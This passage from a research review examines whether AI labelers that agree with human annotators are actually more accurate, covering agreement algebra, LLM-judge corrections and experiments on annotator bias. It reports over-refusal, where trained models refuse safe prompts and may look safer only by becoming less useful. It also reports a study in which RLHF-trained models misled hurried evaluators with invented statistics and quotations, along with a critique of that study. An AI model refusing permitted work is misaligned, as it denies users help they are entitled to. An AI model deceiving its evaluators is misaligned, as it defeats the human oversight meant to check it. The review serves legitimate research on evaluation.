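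Results from other experiments differ on how much damage noise does. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), flipping 30 percent of labels at random cut a helpfulness policy's win rate from 74.3 to 48.7 percent, as scored by a model. Safety may be less sensitive to noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models kept safety scores of 0.74 to 0.90 on a standard benchmark under every noise setting except completely random labels. That study used different data and did not train policies, but its results are a reason to doubt that noise explains the whole gap.

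Lee and colleagues' AI labeler disagreed with annotators on 27.9 percent of harm comparisons, and Gao and colleagues also count these disagreements as noise in the AI labels. Some of the noise may be in the human labels instead, and the safety ratings make that more plausible.

The AI-feedback policy may also have been more cautious. A response can be rated harmless without being useful, so a policy can earn that rating by refusing or failing to answer. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited responses in the Anthropic dataset that crowdworkers had favored as less harmful. The researchers considered 11.8 percent good answers, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5 percent were harmless because the model had failed, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7 percent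 were harmful, but less so than the alternative.

Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models on the full dataset, and these refused between 16 and 34 percent of safe test prompts, while models trained on its helpfulness data alone refused almost none. If an AI labeler favors refusals and non-answers more consistently than annotators do, the policy trained on its labels could look safer while becoming less useful. One of the two examples in Lee and colleagues' harmlessness prompt treats a confused non-answer about embezzlement as safer than an explanation of how to do it. That judgement of harm is correct, but the example also presents a non-answer as the better choice.

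The annotators and raters also answered different questions. Annotators chose the worse of two responses, while raters judged each response separately. When both responses in a pair are harmful, the AI labeler and the annotators may disagree about which is worse. Such disagreements lower their agreement rate, even though a rater would call both responses harmful. The AI labeler might therefore have differed from annotators mainly on pairs that mattered little for the final rating. The annotators and raters were also different people working at different times, and they may have had different ideas of harm.

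Raters found the AI-feedback policy safer, but further experiments are needed to separate these explanations. To test for noise, researchers could collect several human labels for each training pair and train on the majority vote. If noise is the cause, the human-feedback policy's harmless rate should rise toward 88 percent. To test for caution, they could give both policies safe requests that sound dangerous and count the refusals. To test for differences in raters or instructions, they could have the final raters relabel the training data under the final instructions, then train another policy on those labels.

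### Whether more agreement gives a better model

Lee and colleagues also tested whether training on labels that agree more with annotators produces a better summarizer. They compared the two summarizers described earlier, whose training labels differed by 2 points in agreement. Raters preferred the one trained on the higher-agreement labels 59 percent of the time, or 55 percent after the adjustment for length. Lee and colleagues caution that they compared only two summarizers and that firm conclusions need more rigorous experiments.

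In the same paper, the smallest PaLM 2 had 15 points lower agreement with annotators than the largest. A summarizer trained on its labels still beat the baseline 68 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the one trained on the largest model's labels, and the difference was not significant. Yet a 2-point gain in agreement was enough to win a head-to-head comparison. Direct comparisons may be more sensitive than comparisons with a weak baseline, but these figures don't reliably show how much quality improves with agreement.

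Win rates also depend on how a developer uses the AI labeler. Lee and colleagues trained one summarizer by having the smallest PaLM 2 score each response directly during training, without a separate reward model. Raters preferred this summarizer to one trained through a reward model 60 percent of the time, although the same PaLM 2 model had supplied the judgements for both. A difference in win rate between two projects could therefore come from the training method rather than the labels.

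Training a summarizer on both human and AI labels did not help either. It beat the baseline 71 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for a summarizer trained on human labels alone, and the difference is not significant. If the AI labels had mainly corrected the annotators' random mistakes independently, adding them would probably have helped. This is weak evidence, since the researchers tried only one way of combining the labels.

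### What a win can show

Random label errors tend to make a policy worse in ways that raters can notice, so a win for AI feedback can be evidence that its labels had fewer such errors. It can also show that the labeler had better instructions, which probably explains part of Constitutional AI's success. But it can't show that AI feedback removed a bias that the raters share.

Suppose raters compare an AI-feedback policy with a human-feedback policy on 100 prompts. On 20 of them, the human-feedback policy pads its answers, and the raters wrongly like the padding. On the other 80, the AI-feedback policy is slightly better because its labels were less noisy, and it wins 44. If the AI labeler didn't share the preference for padding, its policy loses all 20 padded cases and wins 44 of 100 overall. If the labeler did share it, the two policies split those cases and the AI-feedback policy wins 54.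 The AI-feedback policy therefore gets a higher win rate when its labeler has the same bias as the raters.

Raters who don't share the bias would give a fairer result. Researchers can look for such raters or write instructions that rule the bias out, as Bai and colleagues did. But to do either, they must already know what the bias is and have a reason to call it a mistake. This is harder when the fault is hard to see, as when training makes a model more convincing without making it more correct.

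### Human raters and LLM judges in recent work

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 rely on LLM judges or benchmarks where earlier studies used human raters. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) still includes a small check by human annotators, who were not experts. Four LLM judges preferred its trained policy to the original model in 57 to 62 percent of comparisons and preferred the original in fewer than 17 percent. A majority of the human annotators preferred the trained policy in 50.7 percent of blind comparisons and the original in 8.7 percent, and the rest were ties. The paper describes the human comparison as a diagnostic check, not a definitive human evaluation.

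Studies often use benchmarks when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. *ARES* (2026) reports gains on tests of health advice, writing and instruction following. In *Autorubric* (2026), the average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 during training and then declined. The same grader supplied both that score and the reward, so a separate instruction-following test is better evidence of progress. On that test, scores for eight of nine instruction types improved or held steady.

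Some papers use the same model to train a policy and to evaluate it. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a simulator of human feedback makes the choices that train the policy and also calculates its win rate on new prompts. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does the same with a reward model. To address concerns about this, the paper repeats the experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, which again supplies both the training labels and the final verdicts. This design is useful for comparing training algorithms because they all have the same target, but it can't reveal a bias in that target, since a policy that learns the bias scores higher.

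Researchers generally check LLM judges against human judgements. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes alignment with human judgements as the typical test of a judge's validity, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) calls human preference an important reference for automatic evaluators. A win rate from such a judge therefore still depends on human preferences, though less directly, and is also affected by the judge's mistakes.

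## What agreement with a biased reference can prove

An agreement rate depends on how often the annotators are wrong, how often the AI labeler is wrong, and how often both are wrong about the same pair of responses. A developer whose only reference is human labels can measure the agreement rate but not these three error rates. When there are two possible labels, algebra shows which combinations of these error rates are possible for a given agreement rate. The error rates in the worked examples are illustrations, not estimates for any dataset.

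### The agreement identity

Suppose one response in each pair is better. Let h be the share of pairs on which the human label is wrong, a the share on which the AI label is wrong, and b the share on which both are wrong. There are only two possible labels, so two wrong labels must match, and the labelers agree both when they are both right and when they are both wrong.

At least one of them is wrong on a share h + a − b of the pairs (subtracting b avoids counting the joint errors twice). Both are right on the rest, which is 1 − h − a + b. Adding the share on which both are wrong gives:

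agreement = 1 − h − a + 2b

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derive this equation in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* for any two classifiers, meaning programs or people that sort items into categories. The last term is a problem because mistakes shared by the two classifiers increase their agreement.

Return to the annotators whose shared preference for long answers makes their pooled label wrong on a fifth of pairs, or 200 of 1,000. The identity gives the same scores as before for a perfect labeler and for one that copies the bias, and it adds a third case:

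| AI labeler | Its error (a) | Joint error (b) | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Wrong on 10% of pairs, independently of the annotators | 10% | 2% | 90% | 74% |
| Copies the annotators' bias | 20% | 20% | 80% | 100% |

The labeler with independent errors comes last, although it makes half as many mistakes as the annotators do.

Suppose a developer starts with the labeler that copies the bias and fixes its mistakes one at a time. Every fix lowers its agreement with the annotators. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove a general version of this in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. If several binary classifiers are right wherever the reference is right, and also right on some items where it is wrong, scoring them against the reference ranks them in reverse order of accuracy. To illustrate this, they used GPT-4's answers to a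 multiple-choice exam as the reference, then corrected some of another model's wrong answers to create fictitious models that were 5 and 10 points better.

Search engine researchers know the same problem. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) quotes Soboroff's warning that a language model that writes the correct answers for a test becomes "a ceiling on performance". Human labels create the same ceiling for an AI labeler that is better than the annotators. The paper also tests what happens when the same LLM judge, Umbrela, is used both to reorder the results of existing search systems and to score them. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with labels from human assessors.

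### How wide the range of possible error is

Let d be the disagreement rate, or one minus agreement. Rearranging the identity gives the AI labeler's error:

a = d − h + 2b

The joint error b can't be negative, and it can't be larger than either labeler's own error. If b is zero, a equals d − h. If b is as large as h, so that the AI labeler repeats every human mistake, a equals h + d. And because b can't exceed a, a must be at least h − d. Together these limits give:

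|h − d| ≤ a ≤ h + d

The upper limit applies when h + d is below 1. Above that, it is 2 − h − d.

Suppose the human labels are wrong on 20 percent of pairs and the AI labeler disagrees with them on 22 percent, as Google's labeler did on Reddit summaries. The AI labeler's error rate could then be anywhere from 2 to 42 percent, or from a tenth of the human error rate to about twice it. On 1,000 pairs, the best case is that the 220 disagreements include all 200 human mistakes, so the AI labeler is wrong on only 20 pairs. In the worst case, it repeats all 200 human mistakes and is also wrong in all 220 disagreements, for a total of 420 mistakes.

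Higher agreement with the annotators narrows the possible range of the AI labeler's error rate, but around the annotators' own error rate instead of around zero. If the annotators are wrong on 20 percent of pairs, a labeler that agrees with them on 95 percent of pairs must have an error rate between 15 and 25 percent, and one that always agrees with them has an error rate of exactly 20 percent. A labeler with an error rate of 5 percent has to disagree with them on at least 15 percent of pairs, so a developer who wants a large improvement over the annotators should expect substantial disagreement.

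A developer only needs to know which labeler is right on the disputed pairs to find out which is more accurate overall. Where the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those pairs add equally to both error counts. With 220 disputes, the AI labeler is more accurate than the annotators if it is right in at least 111. Someone with access to the correct answers could settle this by checking a sample of the disputes. That check would miss the mistakes both labelers make, so it could show that the AI labeler is more accurate than the annotators, but not that it is accurate.

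A high agreement rate also leaves room for large errors in a model's overall score. Dorner and colleagues prove that if an LLM judge agrees with the correct verdict at a rate r, the score it gives a model can be off by as much as 1 − r. Two models' scores can be off in opposite directions, so their true scores must differ by more than 2 × (1 − r), or 30 points at 85 percent agreement, to guarantee that the judge ranks them correctly. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and ranking them reliably from agreement alone would require a rate above 99 percent.

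### When an AI labeler can beat its reference

Independent errors make the picture much more hopeful. Suppose two annotators are equally accurate and their mistakes are unrelated. Their joint error is then h × h, and the identity becomes:

agreement = 1 − 2h + 2h²

If two equally accurate annotators make independent mistakes and agree on 75 percent of pairs, which is in the middle of the range researchers have estimated for summaries, each is wrong about 14.6 percent of the time. (An error rate of 85.4 percent would produce the same agreement, but the annotators would then do worse than a coin toss.) An AI labeler that agrees with one of these annotators on 78 percent of pairs, and whose mistakes are also independent, is wrong about 10.4 percent of the time. Under these assumptions, the agreement rates are enough to show that the labeler is more accurate than the people who supplied its reference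 labels.

A majority vote of five such annotators would be an even better reference, wrong on only about 2.5 percent of pairs. The AI labeler would agree with that vote on 88 percent of pairs, close to its true accuracy of 90 percent.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, turn this idea into a formal test that doesn't require fully independent errors. It compares two numbers:

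1. The annotators' average accuracy can't be higher than the square root of their average agreement with each other. For 75 percent agreement, this ceiling is 87 percent. It holds if an annotator is at least as likely to be right when another annotator is right.
2. The model's accuracy can't be lower than its agreement with the pooled label. This holds if, on items where the pooled label is wrong, the model gives the right answer more often than it repeats the mistake.

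If the lower bound on the model's accuracy is higher than the upper bound on the annotators' accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average annotator. The agreement identity shows why the second condition matters. With two labels, the model's accuracy minus its agreement with the reference is h − 2b, where h is the reference's error rate and b is the share of items that both get wrong. The same formula appears in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021). Agreement understates accuracy when the model repeats fewer than half of the reference's mistakes, and overstates it when the model repeats more than half.

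Xu and colleagues checked both conditions on computer-generated images, using correct answers recorded by the program that drew them. Ten crowdworkers picked the most common color in each of 100 images and the most common shape in each of another 100. Both conditions held. On shapes, the weaker of two models was right for 58 percent of the images where the human reference was wrong, and the stronger model was right for about 90 percent.

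They then applied the test to SNLI, a dataset in which five annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model SemBERT passed because it agreed with the pooled label 91.9 percent of the time, above the annotators' ceiling of 90.4 percent. But SNLI has no separate set of correct answers for checking the two conditions. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small number of correct labels for this check where possible.

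A shared bias can break the second condition and let a model pass the test even though it is worse than people. Suppose that on 200 of 1,000 pairs, each annotator wrongly picks the long answer 60 percent of the time, and on the other 800 each is wrong 5 percent of the time. The annotators are right on 84 percent of pairs overall. A model that wrongly picks the long answer on all 200 pairs but makes no other mistakes is right on 80 percent. Two annotators agree on 83 percent of pairs, which puts their ceiling at 91 percent, or 93 percent by the stricter version of the formula for five annotators. The model agrees with the majority vote of five annotators on nearly 94 percent of pairs, so it passes. The model makes the same mistake as the majority on most of the pairs where the majority is wrong.

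Agreement between annotators does not reveal a bias they all share. Suppose a preference for length makes the annotators in the earlier example, who agree on 75 percent of pairs, all lean toward the wrong answer on 200 of 1,000 pairs. Each annotator still departs from the group's leaning at random 14.6 percent of the time, so two annotators still agree on 75 percent of pairs, but each is now wrong on 29 percent. A majority vote of five is wrong on 21.5 percent, and adding more annotators cannot bring that below 20 percent.

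### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI feedback, because doctors often disagree about a diagnosis and nobody can check who is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when the patient's true condition is unavailable. Data researchers now use the same model to combine crowdworkers' labels. It treats the correct label as a hidden quantity and estimates it in steps:

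1. Make a first guess at each item's correct label, for example by majority vote.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how often each observer makes each kind of mistake.
3. Recalculate how likely each label is to be correct, giving more weight to observers with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The method can do better than majority vote, since one careful observer can outweigh two careless ones. But it usually assumes conditional independence, which means that among items with the same correct label, knowing that one observer made a mistake doesn't help predict whether another did.

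Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain why the method needs at least three observers in a single population. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, each observer has an unknown false-positive rate and an unknown false-negative rate, and the share of patients with the disease is also unknown. Two observers therefore leave five unknowns, but the pattern of their answers gives only three independent numbers. With three observers, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers, which is just enough. Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two tests can be enough if both are applied to two populations with different rates of the disease. Their method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations and that the tests are conditionally independent.

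Walter and Irwig's main example is a study in which three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The hidden-label model estimated that the radiologists missed 24, 36 and 25 percent of the real cases. Taking the majority opinion as the truth gave miss rates of only 15, 25 and 16 percent. The second radiologist looks less accurate by either method, but Walter and Irwig point out that this radiologist may have used different criteria, and that correlated errors by the other two would also fit the results. With three observers, the data are just enough to estimate the model's seven unknowns, so they can't also test its assumption that the observers' errors are independent.

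The same ambiguity can make a perfect AI labeler look bad. Platanios and colleagues give an exact solution for three labelers with independent errors. For each two labelers i and j, the identity can be written as:

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2eᵢ)(1 − 2eⱼ)

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are their error rates. Three labelers give three such equations with three unknowns. Now apply them to two of the annotators with the shared preference for length and an AI labeler that is never wrong. The annotators agree with each other on 75 percent of pairs, and each agrees with the AI labeler on 71 percent. The equations give these error rates:

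| | True error | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| Each annotator | 29% | 15% |
| AI labeler | 0% | 20% |

If labelers' mistakes are unrelated, two labelers who agree unusually often must both be accurate. The estimate assumes this independence, so it attributes all of the annotators' shared bias to the only labeler without it.

If the labelers' errors can be dependent, there are again more unknowns than the data can determine. With two labelers, there is one agreement rate and three unknown error rates (h, a and b). With three labelers, there are four agreement rates (three for pairs of labelers and one for all three) and seven unknown error rates. The unknowns always outnumber the agreement rates by the number of labelers, so infinitely many solutions fit the data.

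Platanios and colleagues choose the solution in which the labelers' errors are as independent as possible. On two real datasets, their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. For one dataset, the classifiers used different kinds of evidence, such as the spelling of a phrase or the words around it, so they were less likely to make the same mistakes. If an AI labeler learned from human preference data, its errors are more likely to overlap with the annotators', and choosing the most independent solution would hide this overlap.

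Adding observers makes it possible to detect some kinds of dependence. With four, the answers supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns, leaving six to check how well the model fits. If two of the four share a bias, the fit may be visibly poor. But a bias that all the observers share equally is indistinguishable from the truth.

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models how much generative AI could help with tasks in different occupations in *Nine Raters, One Index*. They treat each rating as the sum of the true value, a bias shared by all nine models, a bias specific to the model that gave it, and random error. Averaging the nine ratings raised their reliability from 0.75 to 0.96, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers warn that this figure doesn't measure the shared bias, which is part of every rating and so can't be told apart from the true value. A panel of AI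 labelers has the same weakness if their training data gave them the same bias.

### Correcting an LLM judge with human labels

Another approach accepts that an LLM judge is biased and uses a small set of human labels to correct its scores. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this for a judge that marks each response as correct or incorrect. They first compare the judge's verdicts with human labels on a calibration set, to estimate two rates. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts, and specificity, q₀, is the share of incorrect responses that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share p of a model's responses, the corrected score is:

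θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For example, if a model is right half the time, a judge with 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity will accept 45 of every 50 correct responses and 15 of every 50 incorrect ones, or 60 percent overall. The formula corrects that 60 percent to the model's true accuracy of 50 percent.

Dorner and colleagues study a different correction, called prediction-powered inference. It takes the judge's average score on a large set of responses and adds the average difference between the human and judge scores on a small set that both have labeled. If the judge's scores on the small set average 10 points higher than the human scores, the method subtracts 10 points from the judge's average on the large set.

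Both corrections work as intended when the human labels are correct. Suppose instead that a model gives 1,000 responses, of which 600 are good, and the annotators reject 200 of the good ones for being short. By the human labels, the model scores 40 percent. A judge that is never wrong gives it the correct score of 60 percent. Measured against the human labels, this judge has a sensitivity of 100 percent, since it accepts all 400 responses that the annotators accepted, but a specificity of only 67 percent, since it also accepts 200 of the 600 they rejected. The formula then gives:

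(0.60 + 0.67 − 1) / (0.67 + 1 − 1) = 0.40

Prediction-powered inference also gives 40 percent, because the human scores average 20 points lower than the judge's. Both methods replace a correct score with the annotators' biased one. Neither would have changed the score from a judge with the same bias against short answers as the annotators.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues define their target as accuracy "with respect to human judgment" and state that they treat human evaluation as the truth, so this is not a mistake in the methods. In their main test on real data, they used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between responses from two anonymous models. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and the researchers used a random tenth of the votes to correct its verdicts on the rest. Averaged over 100 random splits, the correction brought the estimated win rates of six models close to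 the rates among users. This shows that the method can recover what users prefer, but not whether the users were right.

The correction can also miss the annotators' verdict if the judge's error rates change from one model to the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines the effect of estimating these rates once and using them for several models. The formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, so a mismatch in the rates distorts the corrected score more when the judge is weak. Suppose a judge's true sensitivity is 70 percent and its specificity is 60 percent, but the calibration set gives 70 percent for both. A model that is right half the time will then get a corrected score of 62.5 percent. Such errors can make the worse of two models look better.

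On a conference poster for their paper, Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest calculating separate corrections for groups of responses, such as short and long ones, and averaging the results. This would correct for a judge that is more lenient than people toward long answers. But if people are themselves too lenient toward long answers, the corrected score will still be too high.

Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply to any biased evaluator, including poorly instructed crowdworkers. In the example with 600 good responses, a developer could use the same arithmetic with the annotators as the biased judge, checking a random sample of their labels against correct answers. The sample would show that the annotators are 20 points too harsh on average, and correcting for this would raise the score from 40 to 60 percent.

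The savings may be modest, however. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge gives the correct verdict no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, even the best correction can at most double the effective number of correct labels. If 1,000 correct labels would be enough without a judge, a developer with such a judge still needs at least 500. In their experiments, the gain was usually less than a doubling, and it clearly exceeded that only when strong models judged a much weaker one.

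### Biased labels in fairness research

Researchers who study algorithmic discrimination have met the same problem in training records. Suppose a company trains a hiring model on its managers' past decisions about two groups of 100 applicants, each with 50 qualified people. The managers' only mistakes were rejecting 20 qualified applicants from the second group. A model that judges every applicant correctly would match the managers in 180 of 200 cases, or 90 percent, while a model that copies them would match all 200. If the company requires its model to accept both groups at the same rate, its accuracy measured against the managers' decisions will probably fall, even if its real accuracy rises.

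Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, argued that this had misled their field. Researchers accepted that labels were biased when they designed fairer models, then used the same labels to measure how much accuracy those models lost. Wick and colleagues varied the amount and type of bias in controlled experiments. When they accounted for the bias in the evaluation, the apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy disappeared, and sometimes the two improved together.

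*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proved that a fairness rule can sometimes undo the bias completely. The rule requires the model to accept the same share of the people labeled qualified in each group. If the managers reject qualified members of the second group at random, the ones they accept are still a fair sample of that group's qualified members, so the rule remains meaningful despite the biased labels. Under several models of how the bias arises, the most accurate classifier that obeys the rule on the biased data is also the most accurate one on the true data.

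The extra information comes from outside the labels. Blum and Stangl assume they know which group the bias affects and roughly how it works. If the managers had rejected the most talented members of the second group instead of random ones, the rule could fail, and the hiring records alone wouldn't reveal this.

### Biases with a known direction

Defenders of agreement tests can best answer the circularity objection by using outside knowledge of the bias in the human labels. If researchers know which way the bias pushes and which items it affects, they can check where the AI labeler disagrees with people. A labeler without the bias should agree with people as usual on the unaffected items and differ from them mainly in the predicted direction on the affected ones.

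Suppose researchers suspect that annotators give too much credit to length, and sort 1,000 pairs before looking at the AI labels:

| Pairs | Number | AI labeler disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Responses of similar length | 600 | 60 (10%) |
| Lengths differ, annotators chose the longer | 280 | 84 (30%) |
| Lengths differ, annotators chose the shorter | 120 | 12 (10%) |

The AI labeler agrees with the annotators on 84 percent of pairs overall, but it disagrees three times as often when they chose the longer response as when they chose the shorter one. The overall rate doesn't show this difference. The comparison has to use percentages rather than counts, because the annotators chose the longer response more often. An AI labeler that disagreed at random on 10 percent of pairs would reverse 28 choices of the longer response and 12 of the shorter.

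This pattern is good evidence that the AI labeler gives length less weight than the annotators do. To conclude that it is less biased, researchers also need a reason to believe the annotators gave length too much weight. A labeler with an unjustified preference for short answers could produce the same pattern.

With outside evidence, the table can be used to estimate whether the AI labeler or the annotators make fewer errors. Suppose experiments on similar pairs suggest that the annotators are wrong in 75 percent of disputes where they chose the longer response. The AI labeler is then right in about 63 of the 84 disputes of this kind. If it is also right in half of the other 72, it is right in 99 disputes and the annotators in 57, so its error rate is about 4 points lower than theirs. If it is right in only a third of the other 72, it must be right in at least 55 of the 84 to have the lower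 error rate.

How convincing this is depends on the bias. The annotators' preference for a US suicide hotline number, even for users in other countries, is an easy case. Researchers can identify the affected conversations from the user's location and check whether the number works there without relying on anyone's preferences. If an AI labeler disagrees with annotators mainly on those conversations, and rejects the US number each time, the disagreement is strong evidence in the labeler's favor. A bias toward longer responses is harder to check, because researchers need some way to separate padding from useful detail.

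Henseke and colleagues use a similar strategy to examine a bias their nine models might share. They reason that if the models' ratings mostly repeat popular beliefs about AI, the ratings should match workers' answers less well when a survey question doesn't mention AI. Testing such predictions can make a suspected bias more or less plausible, although the researchers say no single test is decisive.

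It is important to make the prediction before seeing the disagreements, because afterward it is easy to invent a reason the annotators were wrong. The method also works only for biases someone has already thought of. An AI labeler could pass a test for length bias while sharing the annotators' preference for confident or flattering answers, and the resulting agreement would count in its favor.

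## Experiments on bias in human and AI labels

Researchers can test for a suspected bias by planting a fault in a response and seeing which labelers notice it, instead of searching existing labels for the bias. For example, they can pad an answer, make it flatter the user or insert a false claim. Some experiments compare people's judgements with a more careful check of the same text. Others show the same responses to people and to AI models, which is the most direct way to find out whether replacing human annotators with an AI labeler would reduce a bias.

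### Factual errors in confident text

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone stops annotators from noticing factual errors. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to vary the style. One instruction asked for authoritative and persuasive text, another asked for cautious and uncertain text, and two more varied the complexity of the language.

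Separate groups of crowdworkers rated overall quality, marked specific errors, and judged how assertive and complex each response was. The researchers kept the groups apart because looking for errors can change how people score quality. To estimate the true error rates, they checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. These are the shares of responses with factual errors, leaving out refusals:

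| Style | According to crowdworkers | According to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they found the fewest errors in the assertive text, where the authors found the most. If the crowdworkers had missed errors at random, they would have reported lower error rates than the authors but ranked the three styles in the same order.

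The "experts" were the paper's authors, who knew what they were testing and may have applied a stricter standard. They also checked only about 60 responses per style, so the difference between 12.5 and 24.6 percent could be due to chance. But a stricter standard doesn't easily explain why the gap between authors and crowdworkers grew from 5 points on cautious text to 22 on assertive text.

Quality ratings correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and less strongly with complexity (0.53). This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings, because better answers may also sound more assertive. A reward model trained on such ratings could still learn to reward assertiveness.

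Hosking and colleagues also used a separate set of 900 responses to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers had marked the errors too, so the low weight on factual errors may partly reflect ones they missed. Their general impression of a response also seems to have affected which errors they marked. They were more likely to call a response factually wrong and self-contradictory when the researchers paired it with the wrong prompt, although neither fault depends on the prompt.

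### Judging answers under time pressure

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known correct answers. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answer beforehand. In a programming task, a program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

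The experiment had three stages:

1. The researchers fine-tuned a model on good examples of each task.
2. They trained it further with a reward meant to resemble human judgement. For reading, they tried a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.
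3. They asked people to judge responses from before and after this training, without saying which was which. The 35 evaluators of the reading test had three minutes per question, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes each. Correct verdicts earned more money.

After the training, people approved more of the models' responses, but the responses were barely more likely to be correct. The evaluators' own mistakes increased:

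| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong responses approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Random mistakes alone can't explain an error rate of 58.5 percent on a yes-or-no question, because guessing would be wrong about 50 percent of the time. The evaluators had not stopped trying, since they used the full three minutes on the reading test in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programming responses from after training.

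The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. Some convinced evaluators with invented statistics or invented quotations from the passage. Wrong programs became harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests more often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems with the original paper's training. The code had cut the reading passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received no passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. The code also cut about a third of the programming prompts short.

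The critics reran the reading test with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had hardly changed in the original study. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study.

Their findings weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. They cast less doubt on the evidence that evaluators approved many more wrong answers once the arguments for those answers became more persuasive. That evidence applies mainly to hurried judgements, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), far more than most people can read in the three minutes evaluators had.

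### The same flawed answers for people and models

Neither experiment shows whether an AI labeler would have done better. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had people and language models judge the same flawed answers. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways and edited the results by hand. Some answers contained false claims, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. Others were accurate but had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each version had a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50.

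The judges were 377 crowdworkers, 20 "experts" (people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country), GPT-4 and Claude-1. All of them except the experts judged every pair in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. The experts judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji reported Elo scores, which the formula given earlier converts into the share of judges expected to prefer a correct answer over a false one:

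| Correct answer | False answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Long, several major errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Short | Long, several major errors | 42% | 69% | 79% | 60% |
| Short | Long, several minor errors | 41% | 51% | 35% | 32% |
| Long, poor grammar | Long, several major errors | 49% | 78% | 37% | 39% |

GPT-4 and Claude-1 were better than the crowdworkers at choosing the correct answer when the answers were equally long and well written. The crowdworkers barely distinguished true answers from false ones, and they preferred a long answer with major errors to a short correct one. But both models penalized poor grammar more than major factual errors, while the experts strongly preferred the accurate answer. Replacing these crowdworkers with GPT-4 would have made the labels better at separating true answers from false ones, but it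 would also have introduced a bias against accurate answers with poor grammar.

Agreement with the crowdworkers would not have revealed this trade-off. Their kappa was 0.11 with GPT-4 and 0.08 with the experts, so by this measure the experts looked no better than GPT-4. The two AI models agreed much more with each other (kappa 0.51). Some of that agreement probably came from shared bias, since both gave lower ratings to short answers and poor grammar.

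Some of the preference for length came from the instructions. The prompt for the AI judges listed "level of detail" among the things to assess, and a long answer with a few wrong numbers can be more useful than a short one with none. Wu and Aji therefore asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. When GPT-4 judged only accuracy, its scores implied a 72 percent chance of preferring the short correct answer to the long one with minor errors, up from 35 percent. Its preference for the accurate answer with poor grammar over the one with major errors rose from 37 to 78 percent. The crowdworkers' accuracy scores remained close together, so the clearer question helped GPT-4 more than it helped the crowdworkers.

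### Padding, jargon and vagueness

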